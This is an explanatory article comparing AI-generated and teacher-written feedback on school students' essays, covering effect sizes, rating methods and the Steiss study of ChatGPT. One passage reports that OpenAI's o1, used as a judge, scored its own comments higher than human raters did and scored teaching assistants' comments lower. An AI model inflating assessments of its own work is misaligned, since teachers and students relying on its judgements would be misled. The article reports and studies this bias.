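# AI feedback on school students' writing: how it compares with teachers' feedback, and when the time it saves is worth a loss of quality

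## Why students need comments on drafts and teachers cannot always give them

Formative feedback means comments that help a student improve a draft or do better on the next piece of writing, whereas a grade records how good the work is. Teachers of writing have long treated comments on drafts as part of the teaching, but a teacher with a hundred or more students rarely has time to comment on every draft. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to written instructions. They can comment on a draft in seconds. Schools now have to decide whether these comments are good enough for students aged about 5 to 18, and whether a teacher should check them first.

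Suppose a class has read four short sources and must answer the question "How did the Montgomery Bus Boycott succeed?" In *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing*, Steiss and colleagues (2024) studied essays that students in Southern California wrote in answer to this question. The paragraph here is invented.

> The boycott succeeded because the bus company lost a lot of money. Most of its passengers were Black and they stopped riding. Also Rosa Parks was very brave. That is why they won.

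The student might get back any of these:

| Response | What the student can do with it |
|---|---|
| 2 out of 5 | Know roughly how good the paragraph is |
| "Where is the evidence?" | Guess that something is missing, without knowing what or where |
| "The money the company lost is a strong reason. Readers will want proof of it. Find a fact in the timeline that shows the loss, and start your next sentence with 'According to the Bus Boycott Timeline…'" | Open the timeline, find the fact, add a sentence after the first one |

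A student can receive a fair score and still not know how to revise. This matters when a school considers software, because a program may score essays well but comment on them poorly. Steiss and colleagues note that some older essay-marking programs score as reliably as human raters, but their comments are less accurate, wordier and more generic than a person's. Evidence that a program's scores match those of human markers therefore doesn't show that its comments are good.

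### What a useful comment does

Most later work on feedback starts from Hattie and Timperley's *The Power of Feedback* (2007). They argue that feedback exists to close the gap between what a student does now and a goal, and that the student needs answers to three questions to close it: where am I going, how am I going, and where to next? The longest comment in the table answers all three. The goal is an argument that readers can check, the student has a strong reason but no proof, and the next step is to go to the timeline. The comment "Where is the evidence?" only hints at the gap and leaves the rest to the student.

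Hattie and Timperley also sort feedback by whether it is about the task, the process behind it, the student's own monitoring of the work, or the student as a person. "Add a fact here" is about the task. "After each reason, ask yourself how a reader would know it is true" is about monitoring, and would presumably help more with the next essay. "You're a great writer!" is about the person, which is the weakest kind because it gives the student almost nothing to act on.

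Two of their warnings apply to comments from any source. The first is that feedback can help correct a faulty understanding but does little for a student who has no understanding yet. A student who has never learned what counts as evidence in history needs a lesson rather than a better comment. The second is that students can close the gap between their work and the goal by giving up on the goal or settling for an easier one. Vague comments and long lists of faults both encourage this. Steiss and colleagues point out that students with little confidence in their writing are especially unlikely to act on a vague comment. Their scoring guide rates comments on five qualities, including accuracy and tone.

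### How much feedback helps

Researchers usually report the benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The most common version is Cohen's d.

Say 30 students revise an essay after receiving comments and another 30 revise without any. Markers score all 60 revisions out of 20. The group with comments averages 14 and the group without averages 13. A one-point gap means little until one knows how much students differ anyway, so the next ingredient is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from its group's average. Let it be 2.4 in the first group and 2.6 in the second. The formula pools the two:

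*s* = √[((*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2)] = √[(29 × 5.76 + 29 × 6.76) / 58] ≈ 2.5

*d* = (14 − 13) / 2.5 = 0.4

If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.4 means that the average student who received comments scored higher than about 66 percent of the students who received none. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. If the standard deviation had been 5, the same one-point gain would have been an effect of only 0.2. A negative d means the group with comments did worse.

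Researchers use the same measure for how much better expert raters judge one set of comments to be than another, and for how much better students write after receiving the better set. A gap of 0.4 in the raters' judgments does not imply a gap of 0.4 in the students' writing.

Feedback helps on average, but it often fails. Hattie and Timperley report a 1996 review in which Kluger and DeNisi combined 131 studies, many of them from outside classrooms. The average effect was 0.38, but 32 percent of the individual effects were negative. Feedback that discouraged people had an effect of −0.14, and praise had an effect of 0.09. The effect was 0.55 on simple tasks but only 0.03 on very complex ones, and writing an essay is surely a complex task.

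*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 435 studies of feedback in education and found an average effect size of 0.48, with 17 percent of effects negative. Hattie and Timperley's earlier average was 0.79. The researchers think the newer figure is lower mainly because they left out studies with missing statistics or no real connection to education. Studies with a proper control group averaged 0.42. Feedback had a larger effect when it contained more information, averaging 0.24 for rewards and punishments, 0.46 for corrections, and 0.99 for comments that also helped students manage their own work. The 0.99 comes from only 42 effects, and the pooled studies cover skills as different as foreign languages and handstands, so it isn't a reliable estimate for comments on essays.

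The evidence on feedback for writing in particular is limited. *Formative Assessment and Writing* (Graham, Hebert and Harris, 2015), which covered grades 1 to 8 (ages about 6 to 14), found an effect size of 0.87 for feedback from adults. But that figure comes from seven studies with 339 students in total, and few of the studies tested teachers' written comments on drafts. In three, teachers gave students feedback on their progress in learning to write paragraphs. In another, trained parents gave the feedback.

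The figures for older students are smaller and probably more reliable. *A Meta-Analysis of Writing Treatments for Students in Grades 6–12* (2023), a later paper by Graham and other researchers, pooled studies of those grades and found that feedback had an effect of 0.34. *Effective writing instruction for students in grades 6 to 12*, a reanalysis that drops the weaker studies, puts the effect at 0.30. In the example above, that would be three quarters of a mark out of 20, which is worth having but easy to lose if the comments are poor.

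### Class loads and late comments

Steiss and colleagues say that secondary students in the United States do not often get individual feedback on their drafts, and that the time it takes deters some teachers from teaching the writing their students need. In 2020–21, subject classes averaged 22.0 students in US public middle schools and 21.0 in high schools, according to *Average public school class size* from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). English teachers' classes averaged 22.0 students in 2017–18, according to NCES's *Average class size for humanities teachers in departmentalized instruction*. A teacher with five classes of that size has 110 students. The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 2014) has asked since 1960 for a limit of 100 students a day per teacher in secondary schools, and argues that small classes are essential if students are to get enough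 feedback on multiple drafts.

Even at ten minutes an essay, one round of comments for 110 students takes more than 18 hours. A teacher who spends five hours a week on it needs nearly four weeks to reach every student. In a nine-week term, each student would get comments twice, the second time perhaps on a piece the class finished some time ago. A round takes primary teachers a little over three hours, since a class that stays with one teacher averages 19.1 pupils, but they also have every other subject to prepare.

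Delay also makes comments less useful, because a comment that arrives after the final version can only help with the next piece. Parents seem to notice. In a survey by The Harris Poll, only 31 percent of parents strongly agreed that their child gets timely feedback on essays. That figure leaves out parents who agreed but not strongly, and the write-up of the survey also promotes the Graide Network, a company that supplies outside graders.

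Teachers are short of time, yet they are also told to do more. *Heavy Hours* (2026), a study of secondary English teachers in a large suburban US school district, identifies long assignments as one of the main pressures on their time. Hyland (2025), writing mostly about universities and teachers of English as a foreign language, describes the same pressure in *EFL teachers and feedback fatigue* and reproduces one website's sixteen-point list of advice on commenting well.

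### From essay-scoring software to language models

Software meant to ease this problem, which researchers call automated writing evaluation, existed long before ChatGPT. Developers typically had to train a program on hundreds of student essays answering a particular question, then adjust it repeatedly using feedback from people, before it could score new essays on that question and attach preset comments to the scores. This preparation was expensive, and it limited teachers to the kinds of question the developers had prepared. A history teacher who wanted to set a new question about the bus boycott for Monday could not use the program for it.

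The comments were the bigger weakness. Utah used a program called Utah Compose with more than 130,000 students in grades 4 to 10. ASCD's *How Effective Is AI in Giving Writing Feedback?* (2025), a research column from a US educators' association, reprints some of the program's advice, including "Try adding strong verbs, specific nouns, adjectives and adverbs." This suggests a next step, but it would fit almost any child's story, and a student cannot learn from it which verb is weak. Students' gains on the state's 900-point reading and writing test were about 9 points in the first year, then 4, then 1. The researchers who studied the program suspected that students used it less once they reached high school, so the shrinking gains may be due as much to lower use as to the program's quality.

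Other tools, such as Grammarly and the Chinese program Pigai, concentrated on language errors, some of which they missed, and gave little help with argument. When Zhang and Hyland followed two university students of English in China for 16 weeks, the teacher's comments covered 16 types of error and Pigai's covered 8. The older software may still help students. Graham and colleagues found an effect size of 0.38 for computer feedback in grades 1 to 8, although this came from four weak studies, three of which had students writing summaries.

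LLMs can give feedback on students' drafts without anyone first collecting or scoring essays on the same question. A teacher writes instructions and pastes in the question, the sources, the student's draft and a rubric (a written list of criteria with a description of each level of quality). Steiss and colleagues told ChatGPT to act as a secondary school teacher, give two or three specific pieces of advice in a friendly tone, and add examples where needed. They also supplied the question and the sources. They needed several rounds of trial and error to settle on that wording, so the set-up still took expert work, though only on a paragraph of instructions.

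Preset comments are at least the same every time, whereas ChatGPT's corrections varied considerably in amount and kind when Lin and Crosthwaite, in a study Hyland describes, gave it the same text with the same instructions. A preset comment like "add strong verbs" is also so general that it can hardly be wrong about an essay. An LLM's comments refer to the student's own sentences and sources, which makes them potentially useful but also means they can be false.

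### Four arrangements

For any given draft, a school is choosing between these:

- **No feedback.** The student revises alone, or hands in the first version.
- **Teacher feedback.** The teacher reads the draft and writes the comments.
- **AI feedback.** An LLM writes the comments and the student receives them without a teacher's changes.
- **Teacher-reviewed AI feedback.** An LLM drafts the comments, and a teacher accepts, edits or discards each one before the student sees it.

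What a school can learn from a study depends on which two of these it compares. If AI comments are worse than a teacher's, that is a reason not to use them in place of comments a teacher would have written. It has no bearing on drafts that no teacher was going to read, and a teacher with 110 students has many of those. For these drafts, the fair comparison is with no feedback, or with something else that takes little time or money. Graham and colleagues found effects of 0.58 when classmates commented on each other's writing and 0.62 when students learned to assess their own. Steiss and colleagues caution that secondary students can be unreliable judges of writing. Still, if students could have swapped drafts, comparing software only with no feedback makes it easy for the software to do better.

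## How to rate the quality of feedback

Whichever two arrangements a school compares, somebody has to decide which comments are better. Researchers usually go about it like this:

1. Choose the criteria, and write down what each score on each criterion means.
2. Collect comments from teachers and from a model on the same essays, after giving both the same instructions.
3. Remove anything that shows who wrote which, and shuffle the order.
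4. Train the raters on practice comments until they use the scale in the same way.
5. Have two raters score some of the same comments separately, and check how often they agree.
6. Compare the scores, one criterion at a time.

A careless choice at any of these steps can determine the result in advance. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), a study of comments on short answers in a university programming course, mentions an earlier comparison on middle-school maths. In that comparison, GPT-4 beat teachers by a wide margin on two of five criteria, but the teachers hadn't seen the criteria when they wrote their comments, and the main judge was GPT-4 itself.

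Hiding who wrote a comment matters because people judge it differently once they know. *Which Feedback Is More Effective?* (Cavalcanti, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which university students couldn't tell a model's comments from their teacher's, but thought much less of the model's comments once they knew the source.

Raters can often recognize AI feedback even when the names are removed. Steiss and colleagues put the two sets of comments below each essay in random order, without labels, but ChatGPT's style still often made its comments recognizable. A rater who distrusts or admires AI can then score its feedback too low or too high without meaning to. It would help to have raters guess who wrote each comment and then check whether their guesses are related to their scores.

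### Five criteria

Steiss and colleagues score comments from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria. Later researchers have borrowed from their guide. In *FeedEval*, for example, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) had education experts rate comments on three dimensions taken from it. The sample comments below respond to the paragraph about the bus company's losses. Some adapt examples in the guide, and the rest are invented.

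| Criterion | Scores 1 | Scores 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to the rubric | "Good job! Add more details." | "You make a clear claim about why the boycott worked. An argument in history also needs evidence from a source." |
| Clear directions | "Where is the evidence?" | "Your first sentence gives a strong reason. After it, add a fact from the timeline that shows what the company lost." |
| Accurate | "You haven't given any reason why the boycott succeeded." | Any comment whose every statement about the essay and the history is true |
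| Picks the most important issue | "Think of a more exciting title." | "The next thing to work on is evidence for your claim about money." |
| Supportive tone | "This is confusing. Rewrite it." | "Your point about money is strong. One way to make it even stronger is to add a fact from the timeline." |

Each criterion has problems. Under the guide, "claim", "evidence" and "reasoning" count as words that tie a comment to the rubric, while "details" and "information" count as generic. A comment can therefore gain points just for its vocabulary, even if the student doesn't know what the words mean. This was the only criterion on which ChatGPT outscored the trained teachers. On tone, "You need to add evidence here" loses points for being a command, though a struggling 11-year-old may find it easier to follow than a polite suggestion. To score the choice of issue, a rater has to work out from a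 single essay what the student is ready to learn next.

Researchers also disagree about how much help a comment should give. When rating clear directions, Steiss and colleagues give the top score only to comments that a student can partly put to use with almost no further work. Chen and colleagues rate whether a comment avoids giving away the answer, and one that supplies the exact missing piece gets zero on that criterion. They think the criterion matters most on a first attempt and less once a student is stuck. The equivalent in essay feedback is a comment that writes the missing sentence for the student, which would probably seem very clear to a rater but leave the student with little to learn.

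### Whether the raters agree

If two trained raters give the same comment a 2 and a 5, the scores depend more on the rater than on the comment. The simplest check is the percentage of comments they score the same, but raters scoring at random would also match sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

Say two raters each score 100 comments and agree on 80. Each of them gives a 2 to 10 percent of the comments, a 3 to 20 percent, a 4 to 30 percent and a 5 to 40 percent. If they handed out scores in those proportions without reading anything, they would both give a 2 in 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, both give a 3 in 0.2 × 0.2, and so on:

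chance agreement = 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.30

κ = (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.71

So the raters achieved 71 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Researchers commonly call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

When two people rate feedback on a five-point scale, weighted kappa measures how well they agree, counting large gaps between their scores more heavily than small ones. In the usual version, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap, but researchers don't always report which version they use. Steiss and colleagues report kappas from 0.71 to 0.84 for about 60 sets of comments that two people scored. The lowest is for accuracy, where the raters gave the same score only 68 percent of the time. Unweighted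 kappa can't exceed the rate of exact agreement, so the 0.71 presumably includes partial credit for close scores. It's a little worrying that agreement was lowest on accuracy, since a false comment can do a student real harm.

Kappa can also be low when raters agree on almost every comment. If two raters each give the top score to 95 comments out of 100 and agree on 94, they would have agreed on 90.5 percent by chance, so kappa is only (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37. Chen and colleagues had this problem when they scored whether comments sounded conversational. Nearly every comment got full marks, and two of their raters agreed 94 percent of the time with a kappa of 0.24. Percent agreement, kappa and the spread of the scores are all worth checking before deciding that a panel was unreliable.

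High agreement means that the raters read the guide in the same way. They could still all be rewarding something that doesn't help students.

### Where ratings go wrong

Length is the most obvious thing that could skew ratings. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FOXGLOVE*, found that models' comments on twelfth-grade essays averaged 87 words against instructors' 38, and that length seemed to explain much of the models' advantage in ratings. Chen and colleagues saw a similar tendency among nine teaching assistants and one model. The correlation between length and rating was 0.50, though ten data points are too few to rule out chance. The assistant who wrote the most, at 83 words a comment, scored below the model, which averaged 61. Some of the advantage may be real, because a longer comment has room for an example. But a 12-year-old has to act on the comment, while a paid rater only has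 to read it once. The fairest fix is to set the same word limit for teachers and models.

An average score can also hide serious errors. Suppose a model scores 4 out of 5 for accuracy across 100 students. Every student might have received comments with one slight inaccuracy, or 75 might have received perfect comments and 25 comments that were entirely wrong, since (75 × 5 + 25 × 1) / 100 is also 4. A school would accept the first model but should refuse the second. The scale itself can hide errors too, because under the guide by Steiss and colleagues a set of comments containing a clear falsehood can still earn a 3.

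Chen and colleagues concluded that a zero on any one criterion made a comment unacceptable, whatever its total. That suggests reporting the share of comments that fail in this way alongside the average score. OpenAI's o1 averaged 8.5 out of 10, while the teaching assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6. It scored 8 or more on 79 percent of its comments, compared with 62 percent for the assistants as a group. Whether a student would do better with the model depends a good deal on which assistant the student would otherwise get. The comments were short explanations of computer code, so the numbers don't carry over to school essays, but comparisons with teachers raise the same question of which teacher the student would otherwise get.

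Finally, raters judge comments for students they have never met. A teacher may know that a student has heard "add evidence" five times this term and needs to watch somebody do it, but to a rater the same comment looks like sound advice. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, asked four experienced teachers to rate comments on the language errors of university students learning English, showing them each student's level. The teachers' agreement on whether the student would understand the comment (on a measure similar to kappa) was 0.39 for upper-intermediate students, 0.17 for intermediate ones and −0.18 for the weakest. They rarely called a comment incomprehensible, which pushes such figures down, but it is still discouraging that they agreed least about the students most likely to be confused.

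### Other ways to judge comments

**Asking teachers which comment they prefer** is quick, and it captures qualities that a scoring guide leaves out. Cavalcanti and colleagues tried it with 30 Brazilian essays in the format of the ENEM, the national university entrance exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote comments from three sets of instructions: a plain request, one based on Hattie and Timperley's three questions, and one based on Nicol and Macfarlane-Dick's principles, which are meant to help students judge their own work. Five teachers then made 150 choices each.

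Teachers chose the version based on Hattie and Timperley 48 percent of the time, the one based on Nicol and Macfarlane-Dick 36 percent, and the one from the plain request 16 percent. But they agreed with each other no more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was −0.02). The disagreement came from differing preferences rather than carelessness. One teacher picked the Hattie and Timperley version 131 times out of 150, while two others mostly preferred Nicol and Macfarlane-Dick. A different panel might have favored a different version.

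The teachers also had to pick one of the three comments each time, so the result doesn't show whether any were good enough to use. No human-written comments were included. The preferred comments were the longest, averaging 75 words against 57 for those from the plain request.

**Sorting comments by type** records what each comment is about, not how good it is. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts comments in university writing courses into seven types: task requirements, concepts, elaboration, clarification, mistakes, praise and other. Two researchers labelled 50 comments at a time and rewrote the definitions after each round, until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.77 in the fourth round. A model then labelled the rest.

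One student in the data wrote a paragraph full of details about the shows and songs she and her twin love. The teacher asked how all these details served one central idea, and who the essay was for. Gemini's comment was that too many sentences began with "I love". That comment is accurate, clear and polite, and could score well on most of a scoring guide. Sorting the comments by type shows that the teacher's was about the essay's purpose and Gemini's was about its sentences. Researchers can then compare the mix of types that teachers and models produce across a set of essays. This method treats the teachers' mix as the standard, though, and a comment of the right type can still be false.

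Matching is a stricter version of the same idea. In *SEFORA* (2026), a collection of college essays with their instructors' comments, researchers split the comments into single points and pair each of the model's points with the closest one from the instructor. Simplified, it works like this. An instructor makes three points and a model makes six, two of which match the instructor's. The model found 2/3 of what the instructor wanted to say, and 2/6 of its own points were ones the instructor made. The F1 score combines the two fractions:

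F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1/3) / (2/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.44

Comparing a model's feedback with an instructor's catches both omissions and padding, which rating comments one at a time can miss. But it also lowers the model's score for good points the instructor left out, and there may be many. Chen and colleagues describe a study of postgraduate project proposals in which a human assessor approved 90 percent of GPT-4's comments on aspects the instructor hadn't mentioned.

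**Asking students** makes sense because they have to use the comments. They know whether they understood a comment and whether it put them off, but they are less able to judge whether it was true or will make them better writers. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), 61 percent of university computer science students preferred comments from a small language model, 24 percent preferred human comments and 15 percent preferred those from a large model. They liked the small model's clarity and direct suggestions. But students can like comments much more than they benefit from them. Chen and colleagues describe a trial in which 459 tenth-graders found a model's comments much more useful than a general instruction to revise (an effect size of 1.19), but their revisions were only slightly better (0.19).

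Students and teachers may not like the same comments. Coyne and colleagues let students like or dislike comments and found no significant relation between their clicks and teachers' ratings. Teachers gave liked comments an average of 4.12 out of 5 and disliked ones 3.83. The researchers think the two groups are measuring different things. That may be right, but the test could easily have missed a real link because there were only 45 dislikes. About half of the nearly 1,900 students never opened the comments, and the rest clicked a button on only about 3 percent of those they saw.

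**An LLM judge** can rate thousands of comments overnight. Chu and colleagues trained three small models to rate feedback, one for specificity (whether the comment refers to the student's own text), one for helpfulness (whether it suggests something the student can do) and one for validity (whether it fits the rubric's description of the essay's score). When the models chose the better of two comments, they matched three education experts 82 to 86 percent of the time, with kappas from 0.52 to 0.62. GPT-5.1, a far larger model without this training, matched the experts 75 percent of the time on specificity, 68 percent on validity and 62 percent on helpfulness, even with the best instructions the researchers tried.

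The training data for specificity favor comments that refer to more of the essay's sentences. A comment on the one problem that matters would therefore rank below an unfocused comment that covers the whole essay. None of the three judges checks comments against the sources, so a false comment that quotes the student could score well.

Chu and colleagues then tested whether better-rated comments lead to better writing. GPT-5.1 wrote eight candidate comments on each aspect of an essay, and the trained judges picked the best and the worst. A very small language model, standing in for a student, revised 300 essays with each kind. The experts preferred the revision that followed the better-rated comments 70 percent of the time. This test is a useful step beyond ratings, but the two sets of comments were very different in quality. The experts rated the better set 4.67 out of 5 for usefulness in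 revision and the worse set 1.30, yet the worse set still led to the better revision 30 percent of the time. Differences between a decent model and a decent teacher are much smaller and might not show up in the revisions at all. The test also can't replace one with real students, who, unlike a small model, can get discouraged or bored and can learn something for next time.

A model may also be biased when it judges its own feedback. In Chen and colleagues' study, o1 scored its own comments higher than the human raters did, and the teaching assistants' comments lower. The kappa for agreement on overall scores was 0.31 to 0.41 between o1 and each human rater, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 between human raters. Using a different model as judge should help, though Chen and colleagues cite evidence that the bias can persist.

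### Judging the revised writing instead

All of these methods examine the comment. Another option is to let students revise and judge what they write. Scoring essays is itself unreliable, however, and many researchers prefer comparative judgement. A judge reads two pieces, says which is better, and moves on to another pair. After many such decisions by several judges, a statistical model finds the set of scores that best fits them. In the standard model, the chance that a piece with score *a* beats a piece with score *b* is

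*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

When two pieces of feedback with the same rating are compared, each wins half the time. A piece rated one unit higher than the other wins 73 percent of the time, and a piece rated two units higher wins 88 percent.

To compare feedback, a school could randomly assign half a year group to get a teacher's comments and the other half a model's. Judges would then compare the students' revisions in pairs, without knowing which feedback each student had received. These comparisons give each revision a score, and the difference between the two groups' averages can be expressed as an effect size. Because the judges see only the revisions, the length and style of the comments can't sway them, and nobody has to agree on what a good comment looks like. However, this method can overrate comments that hand students finished sentences, which improve the draft whether or not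 the student has learned anything. The judges should therefore also compare a new piece that students write without help.

LLMs can take over much of the judging. No More Marking, a British company that sells comparative judgement to schools, first asked models to mark each piece separately and got "baffling errors" (*AI is uncannily good at judging writing*). Asking them to choose between two pieces worked much better. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment* describes a trial with 5,251 Year 7 pupils (aged 11 to 12) in 44 schools, in which the AI agreed with 81 percent of 3,640 human decisions. In an earlier assessment with only human judges, the judges agreed with each other 87 percent of the time. Most of the AI's disagreements were over pieces of similar quality. When the company reviewed a sample of the biggest disagreements, it found that some teachers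 had clicked the wrong button or been swayed by handwriting. Its own page, *Rapid, Reliable Essay Marking with AI-Enhanced Comparative Judgement*, now puts agreement at 82 to 83 percent. These are the company's figures for its own product, but a school could check them by following the company's advice to have humans do 10 percent of the judging.

### Why good scoring doesn't mean good comments

An agreement rate of 82 percent doesn't show that a model's comments are good, just as reliable scores didn't show that the older programs' comments were good. A model can choose the better of two essays without working out what is wrong with either.

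Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI grade your essays?*, had 37 teachers and five models score 20 stories by German students in Years 7 and 8. The scores from OpenAI's o1-preview were closest to the teachers', with an overall correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.81 for spelling and 0.47 for the main part of the story, but only 0.13 for the introduction. These figures are rough because there were only 20 stories, but if the 0.13 is close to right, students have reason to be wary of that model's advice on how to start a story.

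A program can even get the scores right for reasons that have nothing to do with good writing. In the 30 Brazilian essays that Cavalcanti and colleagues used, the number of words correlated at 0.70 with the human markers' scores. A word counter would have done nearly as well there as o1-preview did on the German stories, but it could only advise students to write more. LLMs seem to rely on such features to some degree. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* reports that AI marks on university work depended too much on length and range of vocabulary, and too little on reasoning.

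A model that scores essays poorly may still write good comments on them. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT gave 50 undergraduate bioscience essays higher marks on average than human markers did. The o1-preview model also marked higher than teachers, averaging 4.4 out of 6 where the German teachers averaged 3.7. A model that gives everyone an extra half mark could still spot that the paragraph on the bus boycott lacks evidence and tell the student where to find some.

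## The first direct comparison with trained teachers

A model that scores writing reliably may not comment on it well, so researchers had to compare the comments themselves. Steiss and colleagues did so in ChatGPT's first year. They knew of no earlier study that had compared automated feedback on writing with a person's, because automated feedback had been too poor to make the comparison worthwhile.

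Their results are for an outdated model, GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT. Their paper came out in June 2024, and a month later OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) announced a newer model to replace GPT-3.5. Developers kept access to the old model for longer, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 23 October 2026 as its shutdown date, and OpenAI plans to retire the replacement in January 2027. The study still deserves a close look because the teachers had almost every advantage over ChatGPT, and because the averages concealed very different results for weak and strong writers.

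### How the study worked

The essays came from a larger project on writing in history lessons, which covered students in grades 6 to 12 (ages about 11 to 18) in 26 classrooms across two Southern California school districts. Over two 50-minute lessons, students read four sources and explained why either the Montgomery Bus Boycott or the Delano Grape Strike and Boycott, a campaign by California farmworkers, had succeeded. The researchers drew 200 essays at random: 50 by students the districts classed as English learners, 50 by former English learners now classed as fluent, and 100 by other fluent speakers. Nobody corrected the spelling or grammar before the essays received feedback. Neither the teachers nor ChatGPT were told a student's grade level, which the student's own teacher would know.

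Sixteen people wrote the human comments. They were experienced secondary teachers, writing researchers and graduate students in literacy education. All had taught writing, twelve of them for more than 15 years. In a three-hour training session, they practiced praising one specific thing in an essay and then naming one thing to improve. They were paid and received rubrics and model sentences. Each commented on about 40 to 50 essays over at least two weeks and, by the researchers' count, had 20 to 25 minutes per essay.

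The researchers gave ChatGPT one attempt at feedback on each essay, and supplied the question, the sources and instructions they had refined by trial and error. They also lowered its "temperature", a setting that controls how much the wording varies from one reply to the next.

The researchers gave the teachers and ChatGPT slightly different instructions. They asked the teachers to focus on whatever would most help each student grow as a writer. They asked ChatGPT for two or three specific pieces of advice that the student could act on, and they acknowledge that they could have told it which parts of an essay take priority, and in what order. ChatGPT fell furthest behind the teachers at choosing the most important issue, and the instructions may explain some of that gap.

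Two of the 200 essays were less than a sentence long, and ChatGPT produced no feedback on them. The researchers dropped both. The teachers had received suggestions for handling very short essays, while ChatGPT had not. According to The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet, the human evaluator found some meaning in an incomplete sentence and offered a suggestion. Giving ChatGPT the lowest score on both essays would barely have changed its averages; for choosing the most important issue, the average would have fallen from 3.09 to 3.07. In a classroom, though, two students would have received no feedback, and they probably needed it most.

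Four members of the research team, two of them undergraduates, then scored the comments. They could often tell which comments were ChatGPT's. Notes in the margins also showed that some comments came from teachers, because ChatGPT wrote only a message to the student. Steiss and colleagues doubt that recognizing the source biased the scores but can't rule it out.

If the raters guessed which feedback came from ChatGPT, they probably scored it lower as a result, since people tend to think less of feedback when they believe a computer wrote it. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) describes an experiment by Lipnevich and Smith in which college students rated identical essay feedback as more accurate when they thought an instructor had written it. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly labelled AI-written messages, in which 73 percent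 of the teachers who read them preferred the message with the teacher's label. Raters with a detailed scoring guide are probably harder to sway, but the true gap between the teachers and ChatGPT may be a little smaller than the published one.

The length of ChatGPT's comments may also have lowered its ratings. They were longer on average, which left more room for mistakes, and the raters usually marked down good advice that came with a lot of "fluff". But in the study by Liu and colleagues, longer comments seemed to earn higher ratings.

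### The scores

The teachers' feedback scored higher than the AI's on four of the five criteria. Each score is an average out of 5, and a positive effect size means the teachers' feedback scored higher.

| Criterion | Teachers | ChatGPT | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the rubric | 3.40 | 3.64 | −0.22 |
| Clear directions | 3.65 | 3.27 | 0.41 |
| Accurate | 4.55 | 4.00 | 0.61 |
| Picks the most important issue | 3.92 | 3.09 | 0.82 |
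| Supportive tone | 4.28 | 4.02 | 0.32 |

The teachers' feedback averaged 4.0 across the five criteria, and ChatGPT's averaged 3.6. ChatGPT scored higher on only one criterion, which measures how consistently a comment names things such as reasoning, argument and the use of evidence. The Hechinger Report overstated this result when it wrote that ChatGPT was slightly better at giving feedback on those things.

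The largest effect size is easy to check by hand. On choosing the most important issue, the standard deviation was 0.98 for the teachers and 1.05 for ChatGPT. Both groups contain 198 sets of comments, so the formula for the pooled spread reduces to a simple average of the squares:

*s* = √[(0.98² + 1.05²) / 2] ≈ 1.016

*d* = (3.92 − 3.09) / 1.016 ≈ 0.82

If the scores followed a bell curve, the average teacher comment would score higher than about 79 percent of ChatGPT's comments on this criterion. This figure is rough because the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5.

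Whether 0.82 is a big gap depends on the standard used. Psychologists often call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although Cohen, who proposed these labels, admitted that they were arbitrary, as *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out. Steiss and colleagues call all their effects small, but they use a different measure, partial eta-squared, which is the share of the variation in scores associated with who wrote the comment. On choosing the most important issue, it was 0.12. With two groups of equal size, *d* converts to this measure as *d*² / (*d*² + 4), so a "large" *d* of 0.8 is equivalent to only 0.14, and 0.12 is close to large.

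In the accepted manuscript of *Comparing the quality of human and ChatGPT feedback of students’ writing*, the abstract describes the teachers as "slightly better", but the journal version drops "slightly". Chen and colleagues, summarizing the study in 2026, call the differences modest, which is fair for the overall averages but not for every student.

### Weak and strong writers

Trained raters had already scored every essay for quality. Steiss and colleagues used those scores to divide the essays into the weakest (more than one standard deviation below the average), the middle two thirds, and the strongest (more than one standard deviation above). In each cell below, the teachers' average comes first and ChatGPT's second.

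| Criterion | Strong essays | Middle essays | Weak essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the rubric | 3.78 / 3.81 | 3.36 / 3.63 | 3.19 / 3.56 |
| Clear directions | 3.69 / 3.25 | 3.60 / 3.33 | 3.81 / 3.08 |
| Accurate | 4.41 / 3.31 | 4.53 / 4.05 | 4.75 / 4.42 |
| Picks the most important issue | 3.84 / 2.69 | 3.79 / 3.22 | 4.44 / 2.98 |
| Supportive tone | 4.09 / 4.16 | 4.31 / 4.10 | 4.33 / 3.56 |

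For the middle group, ChatGPT was never more than 0.57 behind the teachers. In a class of 30 with the same mix, about 20 students would be in that group, and the other ten would fare noticeably worse.

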